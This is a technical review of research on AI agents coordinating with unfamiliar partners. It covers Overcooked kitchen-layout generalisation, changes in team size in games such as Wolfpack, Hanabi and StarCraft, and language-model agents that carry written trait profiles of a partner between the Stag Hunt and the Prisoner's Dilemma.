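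Eighty people then played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. With people, CEC agents scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents but lower than E3T agents, which had the advantage of training in these kitchens. People still rated the CEC agents better than the E3T agents, finding them more adaptive and less frustrating, and they collided with the CEC agents less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that adapts to people and gets out of their way can score lower when the people play badly.

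### Do varied layouts teach general norms?

Jha and colleagues attribute these results to agents learning general norms of cooperation from varied layouts, such as avoiding collisions. A pair that always cooks in Counter Circuit can agree to walk clockwise round the central counter. That agreement is useless in a kitchen without a central counter, but "go to a free pot and don't block your partner" works in any kitchen. It also works with any partner, which would explain why practice with a single partner can prepare an agent for strangers.

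Records of where the agents walked in Counter Circuit fit this account. One self-play agent kept to a clockwise route and another to an anticlockwise one, and the two struggled to work together. A CEC agent spent most of its time near the pots, onions, plates and serving area, and could cooperate with either. But the records also fit the simpler explanation that CEC agents had encountered more situations in training and so were less likely to fail in unfamiliar ones.

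Training on varied layouts removes only the conventions that depend on the layout. Jha and colleagues also tried a version of Dual Destination with two green squares and two pink ones, in which the agents score if they stand on different squares of the same colour. CEC agents from separate runs scored 0.404 on the original positions and 0.446 on new ones. These scores are less than half of what CEC agents scored with green squares alone, though Jha and colleagues call the reduction slight.

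Moving the squares gives a pair no reason to give up a convention such as "always green", because it works wherever the squares are. If half of the training runs settled on green and half on pink, strangers would agree about half the time, as in the two-button game, and the scores are close to what this would produce. But the harder game may also have been more difficult to learn, so the scores don't prove that conflicting conventions were the cause.

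### Kitchens generated from scratch

Jha and colleagues' test kitchens had the same walls as their training kitchens. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) sets a harder test. Its training program generates each kitchen from scratch, with up to 15 walls and one or two of each object. The agents then have to cook in the five standard layouts without having seen any kitchen based on them.

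They compared four ways of choosing the training kitchens: placing everything at random, replaying selected kitchens, making small edits to earlier ones, and training a second network to design them. The last method, PAIRED, did best, but its average score of 13.1 amounts to less than one soup per game. Random placement scored 4.2 and the other two less than 1, while agents trained directly on the test layouts scored 217. PAIRED agents solved 14.6 per cent of games, meaning that the pair delivered at least two soups, and the others solved almost none. These scores are for agents playing with copies of themselves, so the agents did poorly even with familiar partners. With unfamiliar partners, the PAIRED agent often did only slightly better than one that acted at random.

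Jha and colleagues object that the program does not prevent impossible kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues deliberately left this unchecked, as earlier work of this kind had done, and found that about a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens could not be solved. Many others required long, inefficient routes. An agent learns nothing useful about serving soup in an unsolvable kitchen, but about three-quarters of the kitchens were solvable, so impossible kitchens are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The agents also trained for about 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for CEC.

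A later project, *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025), generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding algorithm to check that a cook could reach every object. This check takes little compute and can remove many of the impossible kitchens.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues object that CEC agents practise on variations of the kitchens in which they are later tested. They retrained CEC agents and tested them in 32 other kitchens, all mirrored, rotated or squeezed versions of a few simple designs. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in 43 games, while PAIRED agents averaged 19.9. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, but if it holds up, CEC agents can cope with a rearranged kitchen only if its wall layout is familiar.

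### Combining varied partners with varied layouts

In the first attempt to vary both the partner and the kitchen, Jha and colleagues trained CEC agents with a partner that acted at random half the time, as in E3T. The cross-play score in the standard layouts fell from 130.5 to 28.2. They suspect that the random partner and the changing kitchens together made learning too noisy, and that a larger network and more training might help.

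In *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025) also make partners by mixing the ego agent's own policy with random behaviour, but they favour partners from which the agent can currently learn the most. They can combine this method with a program that generates layouts.

Zhang and colleagues instead used partners that were competent but different from each other. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), has two stages:

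1. Train several agents separately by self-play across generated kitchens, as in CEC. Save each one early, midway and late in its training, so that the population includes weak partners as well as strong ones.
2. Freeze these partners and train a new ego agent with them, again across generated kitchens. Six agents saved at three stages make 18 partners.

The ego agent also learns to predict what will happen next. A recurrent network condenses everything the agent has seen in the current game into a list of numbers, *z*. A second part of the network takes *z* and the agent's own action *a*, and gives a probability for each possible next state of the kitchen. The prediction loss is

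*L* = average of −log *p*(next state | *z*, *a*)

This loss is small when the network gave a high probability to what happened. It is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The full training objective is the third one in the earlier table minus λ*L*, where λ sets the weight given to prediction.

The prediction loss has no term for the partner, but the next state depends on what the partner does. If the partner is about to drop an onion into the pot, the network must account for that action to predict the number of onions correctly. So *z* has to contain some information about the partner as well as the kitchen. Removing the prediction loss lowered cross-play scores, though this does not show which kind of information had helped.

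### The disagreement over foraging

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods in a game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals and stay there. They used a two-by-two design, changing the partner, the positions of the goals, or both.

Every method did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed when the goals moved. CEC agents coped with new positions but did worse with new partners, and when both changed, they scored about half as much as CECP agents.

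This contradicts the more optimistic reading of the 2025 results, since practice across many layouts had not stopped the CEC agents from forming conventions that strangers did not share. This may be because the goal squares were pink and green. If the agents can tell the goals apart, "always meet at A" works wherever the goals are, and pairs of strangers would then agree about half the time. In the original Dual Destination game, the squares look the same and random positions often put each agent closer to a different one, so the agents have less need for a convention.

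Zhang and colleagues found conventions in Overcooked too. In Coordination Ring, some of the partners from their first stage carried an onion clockwise from the bottom left corner and others went anticlockwise, although all of them had trained across many kitchen layouts. These partners scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently agents act in the same situation, where zero means they all act alike. Self-play agents trained separately on each layout scored 0.31, so training on varied layouts had done little to make the partners more alike.

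In Overcooked, CECP agents averaged higher cross-play scores across the five standard layouts than agents from every other method, even though CECP had not trained on those layouts and most of the other methods had. They also did better than CEC agents in 100 other held-out kitchens, where methods trained on one layout failed again. In the experiment with 73 people, each person played in Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and pairs with a CECP agent earned the most. People also rated these agents as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

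The evidence is therefore fairly good that combining both kinds of variety works better than layout variety alone. It is less clear whether CECP is the best available partner for people, because the experiment left out E3T, which had scored higher than CEC with people in the same two kitchens.

### Skill levels and individual intentions

A CECP agent may score higher with unfamiliar partners because it models each of them, or because it has become a better teammate in general. Zhang and colleagues' probes give some support to the first explanation, because they could identify a partner's stage of training from *z* but not from a CEC agent's memory. In games with people, the players whom the probes classified as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked, though the relationship was loose.

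The agents also acted differently with partners of different skill. In one situation in Coordination Ring, a CECP agent holds an onion while the nearest pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. With a well-trained partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearest pot, since it can expect the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tends to walk to the other pot and complete that soup itself. To check that such differences were not due to chance, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels for the partners' skill. On every standard layout, every agent's actions depended more on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

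Zhang and colleagues conclude that *z* captures a partner's broad skill at the game, not what that particular partner intends to do. They suggest forcing the network to store information about the partner and the kitchen separately, as Shih and colleagues did with modules.

Jha and colleagues' agents also have no chance to carry a model of one partner into another kitchen. They need memory to learn the task at all, but that memory resets at the start of each game, so an agent can use what it has learned about a partner only until the game ends. The agents retain from training a general way of working with partners, which may include quickly estimating each partner's skill.

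### Blocking states instead of moving walls

Generating kitchens requires a program that can rearrange them, and training across them takes a long time. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* describes a less demanding method that leaves the kitchen unchanged. It trains partners that lose points for coming close to a chosen situation, such as standing in one part of a corridor. They still have to deliver soup, so they find another way. Blocking a different situation produces a partner with a different habit.

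For a blocked situation *b*, a partner's reward at each step is

reward for soup − α / (distance from *b* + ε)

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The ego agent earns the ordinary reward and does not know what is blocked. It practises half the time with copies of itself and half with these partners.

Blocking something essential, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates the reduction in total reward, Δ*V*, that each block would cause, and chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−βΔ*V*). The parameter β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so every block is equally likely at first, but by the end a block that reduces the reward by 3 points more than another is about 20 times less likely to be chosen.

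The method had the highest cross-play score on four of the five standard layouts and was close to the best on the fifth. In Counter Circuit it scored 168, compared with 107 for Fictitious Co-Play and 52 for CEC. In a game where four agents had to reach four different goals, it scored 957 with unfamiliar partners, and the next-best method scored 236. Forty people also earned more with its agents than with the alternatives on all five layouts, and collided with its agents less often.

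Training a state-blocking agent took about two and a half hours per layout, compared with 44 hours for one CEC agent that covers all of them. CEC therefore takes less training time only when agents are needed for 18 or more kitchens. This comparison assumes that the kitchens are known in advance. State blocking can replace varied layouts as preparation for new partners, but the researchers trained and tested each agent on the same layout, so there is no evidence that it prepares an agent for a new kitchen.

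The same experiments suggest that predicting the partner helps, but much less than varied experience does. The full method averaged 279 points across the five layouts. It averaged 226 without a component that predicts the partner's next action, and 126 without the partners that avoid blocked situations.

### Writing a new program for each kitchen

The most recent results are from *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, in which Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written description of a game and asked them to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written partners. The model could run its program alongside a copy of that program and revise it, but it could not see the game's source code or search the internet. This method does not train across layouts.

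They used the layouts that *OvercookedV2* introduced because practice that starts from unusual situations is not enough to solve them. In the grounded layouts, the only cook who knows the recipe can press a button, for a penalty, to show it to the other. In the test-time layouts, the pair can learn the recipe only from the result of each delivery. In the demonstration layouts, a cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner chooses. The table shows average scores with a partner from a separate run of the same method. Scores can be negative because wrong deliveries lose points.

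| Layout | Self-play with varied starts | Best of four earlier methods | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | −17 | 46 | 137 |
| Grounded, ring | −16 | 6 | 150 |
| Test-time, simple | −55 | 6 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −12 | 23 | 218 |
| Demonstration, simple | 112 | 112 | 197 |
| Demonstration, wide | 60 | 62 | 211 |

Chirra and colleagues found that programs worked together even when different companies' language models wrote them, which suggests that the programs' agreement does not come only from one model's fixed tendencies. The models probably had not memorized the layouts, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six and the approach also worked in newly designed kitchens.

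Some of the programs predict how a partner will respond or form a convention with that partner during the game, so they contain a simple partner model. But each program is written for one layout. When the kitchen changes, the language model uses the new description to write another program, which starts with no record of earlier partners.

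## Changing the number of teammates

Adding a teammate can make a trained agent fail in two ways, even if the environment stays the same. A network built for two cooks in a kitchen may have no inputs for a third, so it cannot run. If it can take in the extra information, what it learned in the smaller team may be wrong in the larger one, because the cooks divide the work differently, get in each other's way and see different things.

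Engineers have good solutions to the first problem. These don't necessarily solve the second, although researchers often present them as if they do. A network that can take five teammates as input may still model their behavior poorly.

### Making room for another teammate

Suppose a network receives ten numbers about each cook, such as her position and what she is holding. It needs 20 inputs for two cooks and 30 for three. A designer can reserve 50 inputs, enough for five cooks, and fill the unused ones with placeholder values. But if the agent trains with at most three cooks, the last 20 inputs hold only placeholders throughout training, so the network doesn't learn how to respond when they change.

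A better approach is to apply one small network, with the same weights, to each teammate. Adding a fourth cook then requires another run of the network but no new weights. The agent still has to combine the outputs into a summary of fixed size, which it can do by adding them, averaging them or taking the largest value at each position.

Attention is a more selective way to combine them. The network gives each teammate a relevance score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

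weight of teammate *j* = exp(score of *j*) / sum of exp(score) over all teammates

If one teammate scores 2 and another scores 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If three more teammates join and also score 0, the weight of the first, relevant teammate falls to 0.65. The formula works for any number of teammates, but adding irrelevant ones dilutes the relevant information in the summary, and the rest of the network may not have been trained on summaries like this.

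A graph network treats each agent as a point and each pair of agents as a link. The points exchange information along the links before the network makes its predictions, so its prediction for one cook can depend on the other cooks in the kitchen. All the points share one set of weights and all the links share another, which again lets the network handle any number of agents.

### When the same model calls for a different response

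Wolfpack, a game in which hunters chase prey around a grid, shows why accepting more inputs is not enough. At least two hunters must stand next to the prey to catch it. The ego agent earns 2 points for each hunter taking part in a capture it joins, but loses half a point if it stands next to the prey alone.

Suppose the ego agent can either close in or stay away, and its only teammate closes in 10 per cent of the time. Closing in then earns 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.05 points on average, so the agent should stay away. If a second teammate with the same habit joins, the chance that at least one of them closes in rises to 19 per cent, and closing in earns the agent 0.375 points on average. The agent should now close in, even though its model of the first teammate is as accurate as before.

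The newcomer might also change the first teammate's behaviour. If each of them leaves the work to the other, and the chance that each closes in falls to 3 per cent, an agent that closes in loses 0.23 points on average. An agent that still assumed the old figure of 10 per cent would choose wrongly because its partner model no longer held.

### Graph-based policy learning

Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues (2023), in *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork*, built an agent for teams whose members come and go during a game. Their method, graph-based policy learning (GPL), keeps its predictions about teammates separate from its estimate of what their actions are worth. At every timestep, the agent does the following:

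1. A recurrent network updates a list of numbers for each agent, called its type vector, from what that agent has been doing. The vector of a newcomer starts at zero, and the agent deletes the vectors of those who leave.
2. A graph network takes in all the type vectors and gives the probability of each teammate's next action.
3. Another part of the network estimates the value of every combination of actions.
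4. For each of its own possible actions, the agent averages these values over what its teammates are likely to do. It usually picks the action with the highest average.

Nobody has to tell the agent what types exist. It learns to form type vectors that help it predict actions and rewards.

The third step could easily become unmanageable. Five agents with six actions each have 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, and ten agents have about 60 million. GPL therefore builds the value of a combination out of terms for single agents and terms for pairs:

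*Q*(*a*) = Σⱼ *Q*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ) + Σⱼ﹤ₖ *Q*ⱼₖ(*a*ⱼ, *a*ₖ)

Here *a*ⱼ is the action of agent *j*. The first sum covers each agent, and the second covers each pair once. With six actions each, five agents need 5 × 6 = 30 single terms and, for their ten pairs, 10 × 36 = 360 pair terms, which makes 390 in total. Ten agents need 1,680 in total.

Suppose the ego agent closes in on the prey in Wolfpack with two teammates. It scores −0.5 points if neither teammate comes, 4 if one does, and 6 if both do. It can calculate these totals by starting from −0.5, adding 4.5 for each teammate who comes, and subtracting 2.5 if both come. If it expects one teammate to come with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.3, its average score is −0.5 + 2.7 + 1.35 − 0.45 = 3.1 points.

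But if the ego agent stays away, it earns nothing from the catch, whatever the others do. The 2.5-point correction depends only on the two teammates, so it would still apply. No choice of single and pair terms gives the right total in every case. With only one teammate the formula can always be exact, so this kind of error first appears when a third agent joins. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge more generally that GPL does worse if the true values, or the teammates' choices, can no longer be broken down in the assumed way as the team grows.

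### Results with larger teams

Rahman and colleagues tested GPL in Wolfpack and two other games. In level-based foraging, each agent and object has a level, and agents can collect an object only if their combined level is high enough. In FortAttack, defenders shoot attackers who are trying to reach a fort. Training allowed at most three agents in the first two games and six in FortAttack, counting both sides. The tests raised these limits to five and ten. The table gives average returns in the tests:

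| Agent | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL, trained with Q-learning | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| Graph network, action predictions as extra inputs | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| Graph network, no action predictions | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| Fixed-size network, action predictions as extra inputs | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| Fixed-size network, no action predictions | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |

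A second version of GPL, which chooses its actions less rigidly, scored slightly higher in all three games. Simply giving a network its teammates' predicted actions did not reliably help. The fixed-size network did no better with them in any game, and the graph network did worse with them in foraging. The predictions were more useful in GPL, which uses them to weight the values of its teammates' possible actions.

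The team scored well, but these results do not show that the partner model stayed accurate, because they include no forecasts of teammates' actions at the new sizes. The teammates were also the same kinds as in training. Since five and ten were only upper limits, the agent may have spent part of each test in a team of familiar size.

In further experiments, the agent could see only part of the grid, so it had to infer what hidden teammates were doing. In a separate test, the researchers added unfamiliar teammates. The two best versions of GPL scored 0.76 and 0.80 in foraging, while two methods that do not model teammates scored 0.03 and 0.07. The difference was smaller in Wolfpack, where GPL scored about 23.5 and the other two methods scored 18.4 and 19.3. All the methods did poorly in a navigation game, though the two that do not model teammates did worst.

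For these versions, Rahman and colleagues did measure how well each method predicted teammates' actions, using one recorded episode per game. Methods that predicted actions better generally earned more reward in training. The methods that were best at identifying which teammates were present earned the least, so knowing the size of the team was of little use without knowing what its members would do. The researchers did not break down the accuracy figures by team size.

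### Estimating what each teammate sees and wants

*TOM2C* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) gives its agents explicit estimates of what each teammate can see and is trying to do, whereas GPL's type vectors need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. In the main test, a team of cameras must keep sight of moving targets. The cameras stay in place and turn five degrees at a time, and obstacles can block their view. Each camera sees only the targets in its own view, but it knows where all the other cameras are and which way they point.

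A ToM2C agent first uses another camera's position and direction to estimate which targets that camera can see. It then combines this estimate with its own view to predict which targets the other camera will choose to follow. It uses the same network for every teammate, and attention lets it process any number of targets.

These estimates also determine what the agents tell each other. If camera A decides to contact camera B, it sends B a list of the targets it expects B to follow. B then chooses its targets based on what it sees, what it expects the others to do and what they expect of it. In one recorded game, camera D could no longer follow targets 1, 2 and 4 at once. After a message from A, it left 1 and 2 to A and concentrated on 4.

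To reduce communication, Wang and colleagues compared each camera's plan with and without the messages it received, and trained the senders to drop messages that made little difference to the plan. With four cameras, this reduced the average number of links in use from 9.4 to 6.0 out of a possible 12.

The agents trained only with four cameras and five targets, where they covered 75.4 per cent of the targets. They covered 71.6 per cent without messages and 67.7 per cent without estimates of the other cameras. Removing the estimates also disrupted the messaging, so the second comparison does not isolate the value of the partner model.

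Wang and colleagues then ran the same agents, without retraining, in all 81 combinations of two to ten cameras and two to ten targets. Because ten cameras can cover five targets more easily than ten targets, the researchers divided the agents' coverage by that of a search program that sees everything and tries every combination of turns for the next step. The ratio stayed near 1 throughout, so performance did not collapse in larger teams. However, the search program looks only one step ahead, so matching it does not show that the agents did as well as possible. A rival method with a central coordinator was less stable.

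This is impressive partly because the larger teams gave the network unfamiliar inputs. Each camera adds up the messages it receives about a target. In a team of four, those messages can come from at most three other cameras, but in a team of ten, they can come from up to nine. The network could accept the larger totals but had not been trained on them.

The agents correctly estimated which targets other cameras could see 98.1 per cent of the time and which they would choose 80.2 per cent of the time, where random guesses would be right about half the time. These figures are not broken down by team size either, so the 81 tests are evidence about the team's score, not the accuracy of the estimates. All the cameras came from the same training run and followed the same policy. A camera that learned to predict its teammates in a team of four was therefore predicting close copies of them in a team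 of ten, which is much easier than predicting a stranger or a person whose role has changed.

### One model for the whole team

Estimating each teammate separately takes more computation as the team grows. In *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use one network to represent the whole team. It condenses what all the agents observe into a shared summary and predicts their next observations, actions and rewards. The agents can then practise in games that this network simulates, so they need fewer real games.

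Zhao and colleagues tested whether the network's weights were useful to a different team in the video game StarCraft II. They trained the network for 200,000 timesteps on battles in which each side had two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. They used the resulting weights as the starting point for a team of two Stalkers fighting a stationary defence and a team of three Stalkers fighting Zealots. Both new teams learned faster than teams that started from scratch.

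Unlike the GPL and ToM2C experiments, this one also tested the model's predictions in the new team. At the start of training on the new battles, the transferred network predicted observations more accurately than a network without the earlier training. This is evidence that the model itself carried over, but the test was not zero-shot because the model continued to train in the new battles.

It is less clear that the network carried over knowledge of teammates. It predicts everything an agent observes, including enemies, so it may have learned mainly how Stalkers move and how battles unfold. The team's size, its mix of units and its enemy also all changed together. A useful control would start from weights trained on a different team of the same size as the new one. If those weights worked equally well, the benefit would not depend on handling a change in team size.

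*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) combines separate estimates of teammates with a summary of the group. Each agent first learns to infer its own goals and beliefs from its own actions. It then applies the same inference to other agents, estimating which goals and beliefs would have led it to act as they did. An attention network that accepts any number of teammates in any order merges the results into a "collective belief".

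Wang and colleagues prove that this inference finds another agent's goal if the other agent behaves enough like the observer. The difference between how the two would act on the same goal has to be less than half the difference that separates one goal from another. The theorem considers one teammate at a time and has no term for team size. If crowding makes a teammate take a roundabout route, the detour counts as a difference from how the observer would have acted and could make the teammate's goal harder to identify.

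The experiments do not test a new team size. In one, a single model trained on 13 StarCraft maps with teams of two to at least nine units. Its normalised win rate rose from 0.21 to 0.55 as the network grew from 1 million to 200 million parameters. This shows that one network can learn to play in teams of several sizes, but all of those teams were part of its training. The model also needed an average of 12.3 steps of behaviour to identify a goal, compared with 5.3 for models trained on a single map. This second result concerns the partner model, and it suggests that covering many kinds of team made teammates' goals harder to identify. A test of transfer would exclude every map with, say, five-unit teams from training and then measure how quickly the model identified goals in a team of five.

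### Why two-player Hanabi does not prepare an agent for three

Hanabi has both problems in a clear form. Each extra teammate gives an agent another hand of cards to look at and ten more possible hints, one for each colour and number:

| Players | Cards in each hand | Kinds of action | Teammates' cards in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 38 | 12 |
| 5 | 4 | 48 | 16 |

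A network with 20 outputs cannot give hints to a third player. Even with ten more outputs, it would still have to learn how to use them, because hints work differently in the larger game. In a two-player game, the person who receives a hint always moves next, so a pair can safely agree that a hint about a single card means "play this now". With three players, Anna may give such a hint to Cara about a red 1, but Ben moves before Cara. If Ben plays a red 1 of his own, Cara's card is no longer playable, and the team loses a life when she follows the old convention. Ben therefore has to understand hints meant for someone else, which is never necessary in a two-player game.

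*Multi-Agent Language Models* (Vaithilingam Sudhakar, 2024), a doctoral thesis proposal, explains that policies for two players do not transfer to three because both the strategies and the sets of possible situations and actions are different. Researchers have usually had to train a new agent from scratch for each number of players, which can take weeks or months. Even agents that learned two-player Hanabi with the same algorithm fail to play together in a three-player game.

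The proposal would describe the game in words, so that another player adds a few sentences to the description instead of requiring new inputs. A language model also already represents "tell Ben" and "tell Cara" as similar actions. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) later put this idea into practice with a single agent that plays in games of two to five players and can apply what it learned with one number of players to another. Text solves the problem of fixed inputs and outputs, but it does not by itself enable the agent to work out that Ben now moves before Cara, or to predict how Ben will interpret her hint. The agent's game scores measure how well it copes with such changes overall, but they do not directly test whether it can predict a particular teammate.

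### Combining agents from different teams

Most of the larger teams in these experiments consisted of familiar kinds of agent, but in practice a team often grows because somebody brings in outsiders. In one version of this problem, called N-agent ad hoc teamwork, a designer controls several members of a team and the rest are strangers. Ordinary ad hoc teamwork is the special case with one controlled agent. Several controlled agents can divide the work among themselves, but they still have to adapt to strangers whose number may vary. *PACT* tests mixed groups of this kind, but it focuses more on new teammates than on new team sizes.

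Few-shot teamwork also changes the task. Agents that learned one task in one team join agents that learned another task in a different team, and the combined team gets a little practice at a related task that is new to all of them. For example, two cooks from a soup kitchen might join two waiters from a curry house to cater a wedding. Each pair has useful models of its own members, but nobody has a model of how the cooks and waiters work together.

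The MetaMind experiment closest to this problem replaced one member of each trained team with an agent from a separate training run. After a small amount of adaptation, teams with MetaMind agents won an average of 62.7 per cent of their battles across eight maps, compared with 25.9 per cent for a rival method that shares information centrally during training. The newcomer had learned the same map in a team of the same size, so the experiment did not test a new task or a different number of teammates. Win rates also do not show how well the agents predicted the newcomer.

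A direct test would start with one familiar partner and add a second person without changing anything else. The experimenter would score the agent's predictions of the first partner's behavior before and after the second person joins, and compare them with predictions from an agent that had trained with someone else. If the predictions got worse, the experimenter could let the agent watch the two people work together for a few minutes to see whether it could repair its old model or had to learn a new one.

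## Language-model agents that carry partner profiles between tasks

A language-model agent can store its model of a partner as ordinary text. After working with a partner, the agent reads the record of what happened and writes a short profile, which a program saves in a file. When the agent meets the same partner in another task, the program adds the profile to the agent's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. The model's weights do not change. For example, a kitchen robot might start cooking a curry with a note that its partner works fast, rarely burns anything and does not step aside.

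Any language model can read a written note, whereas an embedding is usually meaningful only to the network that learned it. In *SOM*, a method from May 2026, GPT-4o built a model of an opponent from a causal graph and worked examples. Loading this model into two smaller language models improved their play against that opponent. The game and the opponent stayed the same, so this was a transfer from one language model to another. Transfer to a new task is harder because the agent also has to work out what an old note implies there.

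### Eight traits and a scripted partner

In April 2026, Abdurahman and colleagues published the most direct test of this with language models. Their method, Explicit Trait Inference, has the agent rate its partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits and give brief evidence for each rating. The traits come from a common finding in psychology that people judge each other mainly on warmth and competence:

| Warmth | Competence |
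|---|---|
| **Goal alignment:** tries to serve the shared goal | **Execution ability:** carries out the actions it chooses |
| **Collaboration:** tries to coordinate and help | **Reliability:** performs consistently |
| **Trustworthiness:** keeps commitments and does not deceive | **Adaptability:** changes its approach after failures |
| **Maliciousness:** sabotages the group, even at its own cost | **Efficiency:** wastes little effort |

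The definitions separate what a partner is trying to do from how well it does it. The instructions also tell the model to describe lasting patterns and leave out task-specific rules, which should make the profile easier to reuse.

They tested the method on two games. In the Stag Hunt, each player hunts either a stag, which takes two hunters, or a hare, which takes one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either stays silent or testifies against the other. The partner was a script with two fixed probabilities, one of choosing the cooperative action (hunting stag or staying silent) and one of carrying out its choice successfully. Each probability was set to 0 or 1, or to 0.15 or 0.85 in a noisy version. The ego agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and its actions always succeeded.

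Each game lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran every combination 25 times. A comparison agent saw the same history and reasoned step by step, but wrote no profile. After every round, the researchers asked both agents whether the partner was cooperative and whether it was competent. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses:

| Measure | Prisoner's Dilemma, no profile | Prisoner's Dilemma, profile | Stag Hunt, no profile | Stag Hunt, profile |
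|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging competence (F1) | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Judging cooperation (F1) | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Choosing the best action (F1) | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Shortfall from the best possible payoff | 135% | 78% | 65% | 15% |

The shortfall can exceed 100 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma because its payoffs are losses, and an agent can lose more than twice as much as it has to. Writing a profile reduced the shortfall by 42 per cent in that game and by 77 per cent in the Stag Hunt. It helped most with noisy partners. In the noisy Prisoner's Dilemma, it raised the agent's competence score from 0.06 to 0.71 and its cooperation score from 0.02 to 0.49.

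### Why one trait calls for different responses

The table below gives the ego agent's points in each game:

| Ego agent's choice | Partner cooperates and succeeds | Partner cooperates but fails | Partner is selfish and succeeds | Partner is selfish but fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt: stag | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt: hare | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: stay silent | −0.5 | −0.5 | −10 | −0.5 |
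| Prisoner's Dilemma: testify | 0 | −5 | −2 | −5 |

If the partner always fails, the ego agent should act selfishly in the Stag Hunt and hunt hare, because it gets 2 points for a hare and nothing for a stag. With the same partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should cooperate by staying silent, because it then loses 0.5 points instead of 5. An agent that had learned only to act selfishly with incompetent partners would do well in the first game and badly in the second.

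Warmth also affects the best response in the Stag Hunt but not in this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the ego agent should go for the stag only with a partner that is both cooperative and competent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it should testify against every competent partner and stay silent with every incompetent one, and the same holds on average for the noisy partners. Warmth makes no difference there partly because the scripted partners never retaliate. A person who stayed silent and was betrayed would probably not keep doing so for 50 rounds.

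### Using a profile from the other game

In the cross-game test, the ego agent played one game, saved its final profile of the partner, and used it in the other game with the same partner. It could not revise the profile during the second game. In a separate experiment, the agent built a profile over 25 rounds and then used it, again without revision, in a new run of the same game. Putting the two experiments together shows how much changing the game matters:

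| Game played | Where the profile came from | Judging competence (F1) | Judging cooperation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | No profile | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Updated during the game | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Earlier Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Earlier Stag Hunt | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| Stag Hunt | No profile | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Stag Hunt | Updated during the game | 0.85 | 0.77 |
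| Stag Hunt | Earlier Stag Hunt | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Stag Hunt | Earlier Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Differences of a few hundredths mean little, since the scores for profiles updated during the game varied by up to 0.04 between experiments.

For competence, the game in which the agent wrote the profile seems to matter more than whether the game then changed. The agent scored 0.93 and 0.97 with profiles from the Stag Hunt, and 0.83 and 0.79 with profiles from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Abdurahman and colleagues call the transfer of competence robust in both directions, but 0.79 is lower than the 0.85 that the agent scored in the Stag Hunt with no profile.

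Cooperation profiles built in the Stag Hunt transferred reliably, with an F1 score of 0.70 in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Profiles built in the Prisoner's Dilemma scored 0.78 in that game but 0.59 in the Stag Hunt. That is better than the 0.52 scored without a profile, but still poor. If half the partners were cooperative, an agent that always answered "cooperative" would score 0.67 on the usual version of F1.

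The weaker direction also matters more for play, because knowing whether the partner cooperates can change the best response in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Still, the researchers report that agents with a profile from the other game eventually made about as good choices and earned about as much as agents that updated theirs, and had an advantage in the early rounds. One reason may be that hare is the right choice with any incompetent partner, so misjudging whether such a partner cooperates does no harm.

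### Locating the failures

Abdurahman and colleagues name three conditions for a profile to transfer:

1. The partner's underlying skills must be relevant in both tasks.
2. The agent must recognise how a trait will show itself in the new task, where the cooperative action is a different one.
3. The agent must work out the best response to that trait in the new task.

The script guaranteed the first condition by using the same two probabilities in both games. People are less consistent. Someone who joins a stag hunt, where betrayal gains nothing, may still testify against a partner in a prisoner's dilemma to go free. Trust carried over between games for some pairs of people, but far less reliably than the script's fixed probabilities did.

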